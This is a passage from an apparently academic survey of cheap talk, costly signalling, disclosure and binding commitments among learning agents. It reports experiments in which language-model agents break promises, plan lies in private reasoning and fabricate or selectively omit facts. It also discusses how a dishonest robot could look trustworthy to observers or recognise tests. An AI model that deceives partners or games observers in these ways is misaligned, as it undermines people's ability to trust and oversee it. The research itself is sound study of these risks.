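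Even when the agents' interests overlap well, there is always an equilibrium in which messages mean nothing, which economists call a babbling equilibrium. The worker gains nothing by speaking truthfully if the payer ignores its messages, and the payer loses nothing by ignoring them if they have no connection with the worker's cost. Babichenko and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any other equilibrium would leave the listener better off, which means that no known method answers the question quickly in every case. A designer may therefore be unable to tell in advance whether adding a channel could help. Babichenko and colleagues did find fast methods for computing the speaker's best equilibrium when the number of possible situations is fixed or the listener has only two actions.

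### The running example and the stag hunt

Suppose an agent in the running example hears its partner say "I will cooperate". Defecting still earns the agent 1 more whether or not it believes the message, so the message cannot change its choice. The message is also uninformative, because an agent gets 2 more when its partner cooperates, whatever it plans to do itself. An agent that plans to defect therefore has as much reason to send the message as one that plans to cooperate.

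A stag hunt is a game in which cooperation pays if the other agent cooperates too:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates with probability p, an agent earns 5p on average by cooperating and 1 + 2p by defecting, so cooperating is better when p is above one third. A message that raises the listener's estimate of p from a quarter to a half therefore changes its best action from defecting to cooperating. The speaker also has a reason to keep its word, because if the listener believes it and cooperates, the speaker gets 5 by cooperating and only 3 by defecting.

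The message is still no proof of what the speaker plans to do. An agent that intends to defect, perhaps because it doubts its partner, might also say "I will cooperate", because it would get 3 instead of 1 if the partner cooperated. Talk helps in a stag hunt only if both agents expect it to work.

Repetition can turn the running example into a stag hunt. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and each agent chooses either tit-for-tat or constant defection for the whole game. Two agents playing tit-for-tat get 20 each, and two constant defectors get 10 each. If a constant defector meets an agent playing tit-for-tat, the defector gets 12 and the other agent gets 9. Tit-for-tat is then the best reply to itself, and it is the better choice whenever the probability that the partner chooses it is above one-ninth. A promise can help only because later rounds already make defection unprofitable against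 a partner that retaliates.

### Learning to listen

Learners can fail to reach an informative equilibrium even when one exists. Suppose that a speaker in the stag hunt always says "I will cooperate" but does so only a quarter of the time. A listener that cooperates after the message averages a reward of 1.25, and one that defects averages 1.5, so the listener learns to defect whatever it hears. The speaker then gets the same reward for every message and has no incentive to send informative ones. If the speaker later becomes honest, the listener will find out only on the rare occasions when it cooperates.

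Agents that must invent their own signals start by sending random messages, so a listener can learn nothing from their first messages. In *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey of such experiments, Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) say researchers need to measure both whether messages carry information about what the speaker sees or does and whether they affect the listener. A listener may ignore even perfectly informative messages. Lazaridou and Baroni also warn that a drop in performance when researchers remove a channel does not prove that agents were communicating, because the extra network capacity may have helped them learn in some other way.

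Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, tested this with self-interested learners. Two neural networks, each with its own hidden value for each kind of item, divided a pool of up to five each of peppers, cherries and strawberries. They took turns proposing a division until one accepted the other's latest proposal, and if they ran out of turns both got nothing. The limit varied at random from 4 to 10 turns, because with a fixed limit the first agent could wait until the end and make a lopsided offer that its partner had to accept.

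Cao and colleagues let negotiating agents communicate through two channels. One showed each agent the other's proposals, which bound the sender if the partner accepted. The other carried strings of arbitrary symbols. When the agents could see only the symbols, they could signal one thing and propose another. Self-interested pairs reached 87% of the best possible joint reward with both channels open, and did about as well with proposals alone. With symbols alone they reached 75%, no better than the 77% they reached with no channel. Their messages were mostly one symbol repeated. A classifier trained to guess the agents' hidden values from the messages was right 21% of the time for the first agent and 25% for the second, against 20% by chance.

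Prosocial agents, which each received the sum of both rewards, reached 99% with symbols alone. The classifier now correctly predicted the second agent's values 81% of the time, but the first agent's only 26%. One agent had become the speaker and the other the listener. Visible proposals were less useful to these pairs, which reached 93% with proposals alone and 95% with no channel. Proposals improved their results only when every game allowed the full ten turns.

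These results fit Crawford and Sobel's theory, but the agents had no memory of earlier games, so they could not punish a liar in the next one. Cao and colleagues suspected that repeated dealings would have made the symbols more credible. Prosocial rewards also did not protect the agents that had them. In a further experiment, a self-interested agent trained with a community of ten. When it could tell its partners apart, it obtained at least 95% of the most it could get from the prosocial ones.

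### Promises broken in a single round

Language models can already make promises in ordinary language, without having to invent a code, but it is less clear whether they keep them. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six one-shot games for three to five players. They told each model which actions it and the other players had publicly announced, instructed it to maximise its own payout, and asked for its actual choice. Breaking an announcement carried no penalty.

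On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of cases, ranging from 29.4% for a small Qwen model to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Shi and colleagues sorted the departures by who gained, assuming that the other players kept their word. When a model could gain without harming the group, for example by backing out of a task that someone else had also volunteered for, it did so 72.9% of the time. When every gain came at the group's expense, the average fell to 38.4%.

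The headline figure depends heavily on the study's design. The researchers assigned every possible combination of announcements, including many promises that no sensible player would make. In the Public Goods game, players put 0 to 5 tokens into a pool that the experimenter multiplies by 1.5 and shares equally. Contributing nothing always pays best. A model that never contributed would break five of every six assigned announcements, or 83%, which is exactly the rate for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. In the Diner's Dilemma, players split a restaurant bill equally, and ordering the expensive dish always pays best. A model that always ordered it would break half of the announcements, as both models did. The two models therefore appear to have ignored the announcements in these games.

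Shi and colleagues also had another model rate the written reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. Most of the reasoning showed little sign that the model that broke the promise recognised it was doing so. The prompt asked for only brief reasoning, so what the reasoning left out is weak evidence about what the models took into account.

### Lies planned in advance

In a second experiment, the same researchers let agents write their own announcements. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had groups of five agents play ten rounds of the same six games, using GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude-Opus-4.6. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement after seeing the earlier ones, and then chose its action. It then saw what everyone had said and done, and rated each partner's trustworthiness from 1 to 5 for use in the next round. The experiment ran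 20 trials of each of the 126 combinations of game and group.

The rate of broken announcements ranged from 0% to 98.6%, and no model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude broke none in the Weakest Link game, where the group's reward depends on the member who works least, but broke 61.9% when the group needed a volunteer. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, over 90% of the lies already appeared in the private plan, but only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's did in the volunteering game. The models wrote these plans on request, so the plans may not show how the models reached their decisions.

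The Diner's Dilemma shows why counting lies is a poor way to measure harm. Each of the five agents gets 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. If only one agent orders the expensive dish, it gets 6.80 and the others get 1.80 each.

| Group of five | Announcements broken | Average payoff | Usual behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.7% | 2.00 | Announced cheap, ordered expensive |
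| Llama-4-Maverick | 98.4% | 2.99 | Announced expensive, ordered cheap |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 26.7% | 2.00 | Lied in the first round, then mostly announced expensive and ordered it |

The Llama agents lied about as often as the GPT agents but did far better. The Claude agents became more honest without cooperating more. In Public Goods, too, agents with similar honesty had different results. The GPT and Claude agents both broke nearly all their announcements in the first round and fewer than one in ten in the last. By the last round, the GPT agents were contributing almost nothing, while the Claude agents' average payoff had risen from 5.00 to 6.07, out of a possible 7.50.

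In mixed groups, some agents scored much lower than others. A single Llama agent that announced first among four GPT agents averaged 0.82, while the GPT agents averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and the Claude agents 2.62. When it announced last, after hearing everyone else, its average fell to 0.23 with the GPT agents and −0.10 with the Claude agents. An agent that always orders the expensive dish gets at least 2 whatever the others do, so the Llama agent would have done better to ignore every message and always order that dish. Its losses began in the first round and lasted through all ten.

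Shi and colleagues explain this as a clash of conventions, in which Llama treats announcements as commitments and the other models treat them as cheap talk. Their figures only partly support this. The Llama agent rated its GPT partners below 2 out of 5 on average, so it did not trust them. In groups made up only of Llama agents, Llama ordered the cheap dish while everyone was announcing the expensive one, so it was not following announcements there either. It may just tend to order the cheap dish. The experiment had no groups without announcements, so it cannot show whether the announcements caused the losses.

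When two Llama agents joined three GPT agents, the published figures show the Llamas ahead, 4.38 to 1.53. But the labels may have been switched in places, because the figures for two Llamas among three Claudes nearly match those for two Claudes among three Llamas in the El Farol Bar game, where going out pays only if fewer than half the group goes. In the same game, a single Claude agent among four Llamas averaged 7.40 or more while the Llamas stayed at home and got almost nothing. The Llamas did the same in groups of their own, so the gap was not due to exploitation.

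### Talk and steady behaviour

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reports a much more encouraging effect. The study used four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2). Pairs of agents played ten rounds of one of four games, with or without a one-sentence message from each agent before each round. The games included a Prisoner's Dilemma, the stag hunt shown above, and Harmony, in which cooperating is best whatever the partner does. The study covered 19,200 pairs in all, across six framings such as business or international relations.

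The main measure was how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. Messages cut this from 63.8% to 18.9%. Of 96 combinations of model, game and framing, 71 became significantly steadier and five became less steady. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation rose from 42% of rounds to 72%. Rounds in which one agent defected on a cooperator, the outcome closest to exploitation, fell from 33% to 20%.

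Much of this improvement seems to have little to do with promises. Without messages, most Qwen and Granite agents switched actions every round, even in Harmony, where they had no reason to. Messages largely stopped this. Gemma and Falcon agents did not switch constantly to begin with, and their switching fell by only 14.5 and 8.3 points, respectively. Mutual cooperation also rose about as much in Harmony, where agents have nothing to agree on, as in the stag hunt.

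In a follow-up test with similar results, Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games up to the point of decision and changed only the latest message. Compared with no message, the partner's real message reduced Qwen's expected switching by 12.9 points, while unrelated text beginning "The sky is blue" reduced it by 7.4. For Falcon, the unrelated text reduced switching slightly more than the real message did. But when the text appeared to come from the partner, all four models switched less after real messages than after irrelevant ones.

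### Why the studies seem to disagree

Findings that models break more than half of their promises seem to conflict with findings that they benefit from exchanging them, partly because some experiments assigned the promises and others let the models write them. In Weakest Link, a player does best by matching the lowest effort among the others, so a randomly assigned announcement matches the best choice only one time in six. GPT-5 broke 83% of its assigned announcements. GPT-5.2 broke 15.3% of the announcements it wrote itself over ten rounds, and its rate fell from 57% to 11% during play. The model and the number of rounds also differed, but assigning the promises could alone account for most of the gap.

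The studies also measure different things. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* and *When Agents Lie* compare an agent's action with its announcement, while Lorè and colleagues compare it with the agent's previous action. Lorè and colleagues' results therefore do not show that small models keep their word, because an agent that promised to cooperate in every round and always defected would count as perfectly consistent by their measure, despite breaking every promise.

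Incentives explain some of the rest. In theory, agents should talk honestly when they want to match one another. GPT-5.2 and Claude broke their announcements least often in Weakest Link, a stag hunt for many players, but Llama was more honest in a fishing game. Repetition alone does not explain why pairs cooperated in Lorè and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, because the GPT and Claude agents defected throughout the Diner's Dilemma, which also had ten rounds. Group size may matter, since an agent in a group of five cannot withhold cooperation from one defector without hurting the other three. No experiment has run the same models through both designs, so the effect of the models themselves is unknown.

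### What talk can do against exploitation

Agents can use messages to settle on one of several equilibria and to state terms, such as the lowest payment a worker will accept. They can then check later behaviour against those terms. If the payer in the Escape Room had announced a payment of 2 for each pull of the lever, the worker could have checked each payment against that figure and stopped after the first breach, at a loss of 1, instead of continuing unpaid.

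Such a check can also give the payer a reason to keep its word. With a prize of 10, the payer keeps 8 in each episode in which it pays. If it pays nothing once, it keeps 10, and then gets nothing more from a worker that stays away. Paying is better when

8/(1 − γ) > 10

that is, when γ is above 0.2. The threat of losing the worker does the work here, and the promise only makes clear what counts as a breach. In a last episode, or with a partner it will never meet again, the payer still gains 2 by breaking its word. The worker must also act on what it finds. The lone Llama agent saw every broken announcement, gave its GPT partners low marks for trust, and went on ordering the cheap dish.

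An agent can always protect itself from false messages by ignoring all messages, but then it gives up any gains from coordination. To rely on a promise in a single encounter, it needs either a signal that a dishonest partner could not fake or would lose too much by sending, or a commitment that the partner cannot undo. When partners change often, a record of broken promises deters an agent that has promised payment only if the record reaches its next partners.

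## Signals that are costly, verifiable or fixed in advance

An agent has reason to believe a message if a dishonest sender could not profit by copying it. A costly signal is an act burdensome enough that only the kind of agent the receiver hopes to find would gain by doing it. When claims are verifiable, the sender can stay silent but cannot lie. A signalling rule fixed in advance commits the sender to a way of reporting before it knows the facts. All three can make a message more credible than cheap talk, but none guarantees that the receiver gets much of the benefit.

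### When a cost separates honest from dishonest

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) began the theory of costly signals with a model of hiring. An employer cannot observe how productive applicants are but can see their education. Some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. An amount y of education costs the less productive applicants y and the more productive ones y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive applicants skip education if 2 − y* is below 1, and the more productive ones acquire y* if 2 − y*/2 is above 1. Both conditions hold for any y* between 1 and 2, so the employer can tell the two groups apart perfectly by their education, even though education adds nothing to productivity.

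In Spence's model the groups differ in what they pay for the signal. They can also differ in what they gain from it. In general, a signal separates reliable partners from exploiters if

V(reliable) − c(reliable) > 0 > V(exploiter) − c(exploiter)

where V is the value of being trusted and c is the cost of the signal. Suppose trust is worth 6 to a reliable partner and 3 to an exploiter, and both pay the same cost. Any cost between 3 and 6 separates them. At a cost of 4, the reliable partner comes out 2 ahead and an exploiter would lose 1. But if trust is worth 6 to the exploiter and 3 to the reliable partner, no cost works, because the exploiter will pay any price that the reliable partner will.

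In a single round of the running example, an agent gains 2 from its partner's cooperation whether or not it cooperates itself, so a signal that costs every agent the same cannot separate cooperators from defectors. It can when the game is repeated. With the earlier payoffs for a discount factor of 0.9, a tit-for-tat player gets 20 with a tit-for-tat partner and 9 with a constant defector, a difference of 11. A constant defector gets 12 and 10 with the same partners, a difference of only 2. Any one-off cost between 2 and 11 would therefore separate the two types.

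That range depends on how fast the partner retaliates. Each extra round of cooperation from the partner gives the defector another 2, before discounting. If the partner takes eight rounds to stop cooperating, trust is worth about 11.4 to the defector, and no signal cost separates defectors from cooperators. Costly signals therefore work worst when the partner learns slowly, like the worker in the Escape Room that keeps pulling the lever long after its rewards have stopped.

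Learners would also have to discover what the signal means. Spence describes a loop in which the employer's beliefs determine wages, wages determine who gets an education, and the employer then revises its beliefs after seeing how productive its hires are. An equilibrium is a set of beliefs that the resulting data confirm. Learners that begin by signalling at random have as much trouble starting this loop as they do with cheap talk. The sender also gives up reward immediately and benefits only after its partner has learned to respond, the same delay that made a "give reward" action hard to learn.

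A signal that works can still leave all applicants worse off. If a quarter of applicants are less productive and nobody signals, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.75. If y* is 1.5, the more productive applicants get 2 but spend 0.75 on education, which leaves them with 1.25, and the less productive get 1. By the same reasoning, a population of mostly reliable agents might do better to tolerate a few exploiters than to require agents to signal that they are reliable.

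### When silence gives the sender away

An agent that can prove its claims may not need costly signals to be believed. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a salesman who can reveal or conceal facts about a product but cannot misstate them. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman conceals is as bad as it could be, so the salesman does best to reveal everything. Milgrom credits Grossman with essentially the same argument.

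This reasoning, often called unravelling, works in steps. Suppose a payer in the Escape Room can disclose what share of its past promises it kept, and that 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% are equally likely. If all payers stayed silent, a worker would assume 50%, so payers at 75 and 100% would do better to disclose. Those still silent would then average 25%, so a payer at 50% would disclose too. That would lower the average to 12.5%, so a payer at 25% would also disclose. Only a payer that has never kept a promise gains nothing by disclosing.

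This requires the worker to know that the payer has a record to show. Suppose half of all payers are new and have no record, and a worker expects 50% from a newcomer. Payers at 0 and 25% will then stay silent and pass for newcomers. This lowers the expected rate for a silent payer to about 39%, so payers at 50% and above still disclose. Milgrom's result likewise assumes that the buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know." If the buyer can take in only a few facts, then in one equilibrium the salesman presents the most favourable ones, much as an agent does when it shows a partner ten good episodes out of a thousand.

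Unravelling also depends on receivers being suspicious enough, and language models often aren't. In *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026), one model described a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car to another. The sender knew 12 or 24 attributes, half of them checkable, and incurred a small penalty for each one it mentioned. The receiver could check a few attributes, also at a penalty, and then had to estimate all of them. With 24 attributes, senders left out at least half, weighted by importance. Yet three of the five models, as receivers, estimated the missing attributes on average at almost exactly what they would have expected without any message. These receivers seem to have inferred hardly anything from silence, although the penalty for mentioning an attribute meant that silence wasn't proof of bad news.

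A check can also work as a costly signal, because a penalty for detected lies makes false claims riskier than true ones. If a successful lie gains the sender 3 and a detected one loses it 10, lying has a negative expected payoff once the receiver checks more than 3/13 of such claims, about 23%. Mahmud and colleagues imposed such a penalty. Kimi K2 Thinking did well in the smaller version of their setup by inventing facts, but lost its lead in the larger one, where receivers caught it more often.

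They also tested one pair, Grok 4.1 Fast as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver, under different rules. With no checks and no cost for claims, the sender invented and exaggerated far more. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about anything the sender mentioned, the sender almost stopped inventing claims and selectively omitted information instead. The receiver's estimates were most accurate under this rule and least accurate with no checks. The models' parameters did not change during the experiment, so it measures how existing models handle evidence, not what agents would learn over many encounters.

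### What a learning agent could prove

A learning agent could offer several kinds of proof, none of them complete. A tamper-proof log can prove what the agent did, but not what it will do next. An agent with a small policy can reveal all of it. Tit-for-tat in the running example has only three entries (the first move, the reply to cooperation and the reply to defection), so a partner can read them and see that it would not gain by defecting. But even with every parameter of a large neural network, a partner cannot list what the network would do in every situation. The partner could run tests, but a dishonest agent might recognise them.

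If an agent is still learning, a policy that was cooperative when disclosed can change at the next update. The agent would therefore also have to prove either what reward it learns from and by what rule, or that it has stopped learning. Its makers may have little reason to provide any of this. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI companies can gain more users by making systems look trustworthy than by making their claims checkable.

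Disclosure can also hurt the agent that discloses. If the worker in the Escape Room proved that it would accept 1, its partner would have no reason to offer more. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested this danger with ten recent models. Two copies of a model traded two resources, each trying to maximise its own gain. The researchers told each copy either how its partner ranked the resources or exactly how much its partner valued them. With exact values, total gains fell from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum for GPT-6 Sol but rose from 72.1% to 85.6% for Claude Sonnet 5. Several models made more counteroffers that increased their own share but reduced the total.

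The effect was larger in an auction with three buyers and three sellers, where each agent named one price and could not revise it. Telling everyone all the values and costs, instead of only their order, cut Claude Opus 5.5's gains from 94.6% of the maximum to 64.1%, because agents demanded too much and profitable trades fell through. This was not exploitation in Chelărescu's sense, since any agent could decline a bad deal and keep what it had. Still, an agent should distinguish evidence that it will keep its word, which makes a deal safer for its partner, from evidence of how little it would accept, which mostly helps the partner demand better terms.

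### Rules fixed before the facts are known

A sender that cannot prove anything can still inform the receiver if it commits to a reporting rule. Bergemann and Morris, in *Information Design*, trace the usual formulation to Kamenica and Gentzkow, who in 2011 called choosing such a rule "Bayesian persuasion". The receiver uses the message and its knowledge of the rule to work out how likely each situation is, then takes the action that is best for itself.

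The sender can simply recommend an action, provided that the receiver does at least as well by following the recommendation as by doing anything else. This is the obedience constraint:

Σₛ P(s) φ(a | s) [u(s, a) − u(s, a′)] ≥ 0 for every recommended action a and every alternative a′

P(s) is the probability of situation s, φ(a | s) is the probability that the rule recommends a in that situation, and u is the receiver's reward.

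In the standard example, a professor recommends students to an employer. One student in three is strong. The employer gets 1 for hiring a strong student, −1 for a weak one and 0 for hiring nobody, and the professor gets 1 for every student hired. Without information, the employer hires nobody. If the professor recommends every strong student and a share x of the weak ones, the obedience constraint for hiring is

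1/3 − (2/3)x ≥ 0

so x can be as high as one half.

| Professor's rule | Professor's average reward | Employer's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0 | 0 |
| Recommend only strong students | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Also recommend half of the weak ones | 2/3 | 0 |

The last rule is best for the professor if the employer hires when it is indifferent. The employer follows every recommendation and gets exactly its outside option, like a worker paid 1 to pull a lever that costs 1 to pull. Its exploitation is 0 by Chelărescu's measure, although the professor keeps all the value of the information. If the professor secretly dropped the rule and recommended everyone, an employer that kept hiring would lose an average of 1/3 per student, which would be exploitation.

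### Teaching a sender to persuade

Agents that learn by trial and error have no obvious way to commit to a rule. Lin, Li and colleagues tried to have them learn one instead in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023). In their Markov signalling game, the sender sees the full state and sends a message at each step. The receiver sees only part of the state, chooses an action and learns to maximise its total reward over time. Sending a message has no direct effect on the sender's reward, which the sender can influence only through the receiver's actions.

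An ordinary policy-gradient learner would treat a message as just another action. Lin and colleagues add a term for how the message changes the receiver's choice. The sender adjusts its rule φ in proportion to

E[ W(s, a) ( ∇ log π(a | o, σ) + ∇ log φ(σ | s, o) ) ]

where σ is the message, o is what the receiver sees for itself, π is the receiver's policy, and W is the sender's expected return when the receiver takes action a in state s. The first gradient is the added term. To compute it, the sender needs access to the receiver's policy during training, which is possible in a simulation but not with an independent partner.

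The method also penalises the sender for breaking an extended obedience constraint. This constraint requires that, for each message, the receiver does at least as well with its usual response as with its response to any other message. Lin and colleagues use general signals instead of direct recommendations because bad advice early in training can lead the pair into a babbling equilibrium.

In the professor's game, learners without the constraint ended up with no useful communication and no hiring, the worst outcome for both. Learners with the constraint found the professor's best rule, with or without the added gradient. DIAL, an older method in which the sender learns only from the receiver's feedback, led to honest reports. In a second game, the receiver searches a small grid for a green apple, while the sender knows where the apples are and wants the receiver to reach a red one. The added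 gradient mattered in this game, and the sender earned less when the receiver could see more for itself.

In Lin and colleagues' results for the professor's game, the unconstrained learners also interacted repeatedly, and communication still failed. This is evidence against their suggestion that repeated interaction can replace the commitment the theory assumes. Once the employer hires every recommended student, a self-interested professor gains by recommending everyone. The penalty prevents this, so it acts as a commitment, and whoever trains the sender has to impose it. A receiver has no such protection against a sender trained without the penalty.

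The receiver's best protection may be to refuse to act on the sender's signals. When the professor recommends half of the weak students, the employer gains nothing by hiring, so it could stop without losing anything and wait for more honest reports, while the professor would lose 2/3 per student. Lin and colleagues recognise this possibility but leave receivers that anticipate the sender's learning to future work. Instead, they require the sender to leave the receiver a margin above its outside option. Larger margins made the professor more honest, until its reports were close to the truth.

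*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to language models, with the professor writing actual letters. The method searches over the prompts given to the two models for a pair that neither side can improve on, and it expresses the commitment and the obedience constraint in words. It reproduced the classic results and found persuasive strategies in courtroom and law-enforcement dialogues. Like the 2023 method, it optimizes for the sender's outcome.

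The obedience constraint also appears in work on evidence. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) studies a game in which the sender can prove its claims and choose among messages at random. An outcome of this game is an equilibrium exactly when it satisfies obedience and an incentive constraint on the sender.

### Locking the door or keeping away from it

An agent can also signal through its ordinary actions. In *Planning for Signaling in Low-Trust Environments*, Rani, Caglar and Sreedharan (2026) consider a cleaning robot whose owner fears it will steal valuables from another room. They describe the owner's expectations as a list of actions the robot must not take in certain states. They then calculate Q(s, a), the return a robot interested only in breaking these rules could expect after taking action a in state s.

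One strategy, preemptive commitment, is to reach a point where Q is 0 as soon as possible, after which the robot can no longer break a rule. For example, it might lock the door to the room. The other strategy, legible avoidance, is to choose the actions with the lowest Q wherever possible, while still doing the job well enough. The robot takes a visible detour around the valuables. Preemptive commitment took under 0.05 seconds to compute but was impossible in two of the four test environments, which had no door to close. Legible avoidance worked in all four and took between 0.14 and 24 seconds.

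Thirty people then watched simulated robots of unknown origin and could stop any that seemed to threaten a valuable object. Each person saw both strategies and a robot that did its job as efficiently as possible.

| Robot's behaviour | Overall trust (1–7) | Suspected intent to harm (1–7) | People who stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 4.70 | 2.40 | 4 of 30 |
| Preemptive commitment | 4.43 | 2.47 | 8 of 30 |
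| Legible avoidance | 4.93 | 1.40 | 2 of 30 |

Overall trust did not differ significantly between the robots, but people suspected the avoiding robot of harmful intent significantly less than the other two, and found it more predictable. Rani and colleagues think people stopped the committing robot most often because it had to approach the valuables to make them safe. The stakes were low, and too few people stopped a robot to support firm conclusions.

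Spence's condition suggests that these observers trusted the wrong robot. A thief that locks the door gives up everything it hoped to steal, while an honest robot loses only a little time, so locking the door separates them. But a thief can take the same detour as an honest robot and come back when nobody is watching. The calculation behind legible avoidance does not account for this because it compares the robot with a thief that goes straight for the valuables, not one trying to look honest.

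These robots planned their routes in advance and did not learn, and the people watching did not interact with them repeatedly. Lin and colleagues trained both agents, but their messages cost nothing to send. None of these experiments tests whether two learning agents would discover a costly signal, or whether an exploiter that is also learning would find a way to copy it at little cost.

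## Binding commitments about actions

An agent makes a commitment when it restricts its own later actions in a way it cannot undo at will. The cleaning robot that locked a door did this physically. Agents that make deals more often hand the decision to something that will act as agreed, such as a delegate with fixed instructions or the system that runs the agents. A partner can then rely on a promise even if the agent would gain by breaking it. But an agent that binds itself in the wrong way becomes easier to exploit.

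### One-sided and conditional promises

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes unilateral commitments, which one agent can make alone, from multilateral ones, which take effect only if several agents consent. It also divides both kinds into unconditional commitments and those that depend on what others do.

If one agent in the running example binds itself to cooperate, its partner defects, because it gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. The bound agent gets 0. It would have got 1 if both had learned alone, so its exploitation by Chelărescu's measure is 1, although nobody lied or broke a promise. The commitment removed the partner's fear of meeting a defector but not its greed. In the stag hunt, greed gives no reason to defect, so the same one-sided commitment would be enough to make the partner cooperate.

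A conditional commitment also deals with greed. Each agent may commit to cooperating if the other agent has made the same commitment and defecting otherwise. It may also stay uncommitted and either cooperate or defect.

| | Other commits to the rule | Other cooperates, uncommitted | Other defects, uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Commit to the rule** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Cooperate, uncommitted** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
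| **Defect, uncommitted** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the partner does, an agent using the rule earns at least as much as it would with either alternative, and never less than 1. When both agents use it, each gets 2, and an agent that drops it gets only 1 or 0. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the same example with divorce lawyers, where a flexible lawyer cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. The rule protects only agents that use it. An agent using it earns 3 by exploiting a partner that cooperates without committing, because that partner's choice is private and the agent cannot tell it from a defector.

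### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues proved that, for every two-player game with finitely many actions, a single set of conditional commitment devices can support in equilibrium any average payoffs the players could jointly produce, provided that each player gets at least its minimum. A player's minimum is the payoff a hostile opponent could hold it to. In the running example it is 1, since an agent can always defect.

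The theorem assumes that each device can identify the other player's device and responds to it with a definite action, and that neither player can change devices after choosing one. Both players know the payoffs and the available devices, and either may play the original game without committing.

In the proof, each player submits a joint plan, which may be a lottery over outcomes, along with a number between 0 and 1 and a fallback action. If the two plans match, the devices add the numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to draw from the lottery. If either player picks its number at random, the draw is fair whatever number the other submits. If the plans differ, each player uses its fallback, chosen to hold the other to the minimum.

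The theorem also covers lopsided outcomes. Two agents in the running example could commit to a lottery in which half the time both cooperate, and otherwise the first defects while the second cooperates. The first then averages 2.5 and the second averages 1, exactly its outside option. So the theorem shows that a fair deal is possible, but gives no reason to expect one. Kalai and colleagues point out that agents would have to coordinate on one of many equilibria, and that cheap talk could help them do so.

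The proof extends to more players if those punishing a deviator can coordinate. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) gives a corresponding result for players with private information. Their deals must also give no player a reason to misrepresent what it knows.

### Circular promises

Conditional promises can contradict one another. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. In the running example, if one agent promises to match the other's action and the other promises to do the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies both promises. If both promise to match, mutual cooperation and mutual defection each satisfy both promises.

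Howard avoided this in 1971 with an infinite hierarchy in which rules at each level respond to rules at the level below. Kalai and colleagues later found a simpler way, in which a device responds to the other player's device rather than to the action that device produces. "We will match any posted price" is then acceptable, because the posted price is part of the competitor's advertisement and does not depend on anyone's response. Somebody, such as the newspaper, has to reject advertisements that do not determine a price.

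### Programs that read each other

Computer programs are well suited to making commitments because one program can read another's code. In program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, each player submits a program that reads the other's code and then acts. One such program cooperates if the other is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither would gain by submitting a different one.

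However, a single extra comment in the code makes the two programs defect on each other. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* raises the same objection to commitment devices in general, since those that check for a particular identity exclude others that would have made the same decision. This problem nearly rules out the approach for learning agents, because two neural networks trained separately almost never have the same parameters. A program could instead search for a proof that its partner will cooperate, but Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that this may be impossible when the partner is a large neural network.

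In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed running the partner's program instead. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the partner playing against it and copies the simulated action. If the partner uses the same program, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates immediately and each earlier program copies that action. With ε at 0.05, this takes 20 runs on average.

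If the partner cooperates with probability q in the running example, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and the partner's average payoff is

1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q

This increases with q as long as ε is below one half, so the partner does best to cooperate every time. The condition on ε matches the condition for tit-for-tat, that γ be above one half. Cooper and colleagues explain that this is because the chain of simulations works like a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. Like tit-for-tat, the program does slightly worse against a constant defector than it would by defecting, averaging 1 − ε, or 0.95.

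The method fails with three players. If each program simulates two others with probability 1 − ε, each run starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so for small ε their number grows exponentially. Simulating just one randomly chosen player avoids this but may not reveal whom to punish, since a player who defects in the simulation may be punishing someone else. Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. Their programs can then support any outcome that gives every player more than its minimum. They also prove that without shared randomness, simulation cannot support every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

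### Delegating to a mediator

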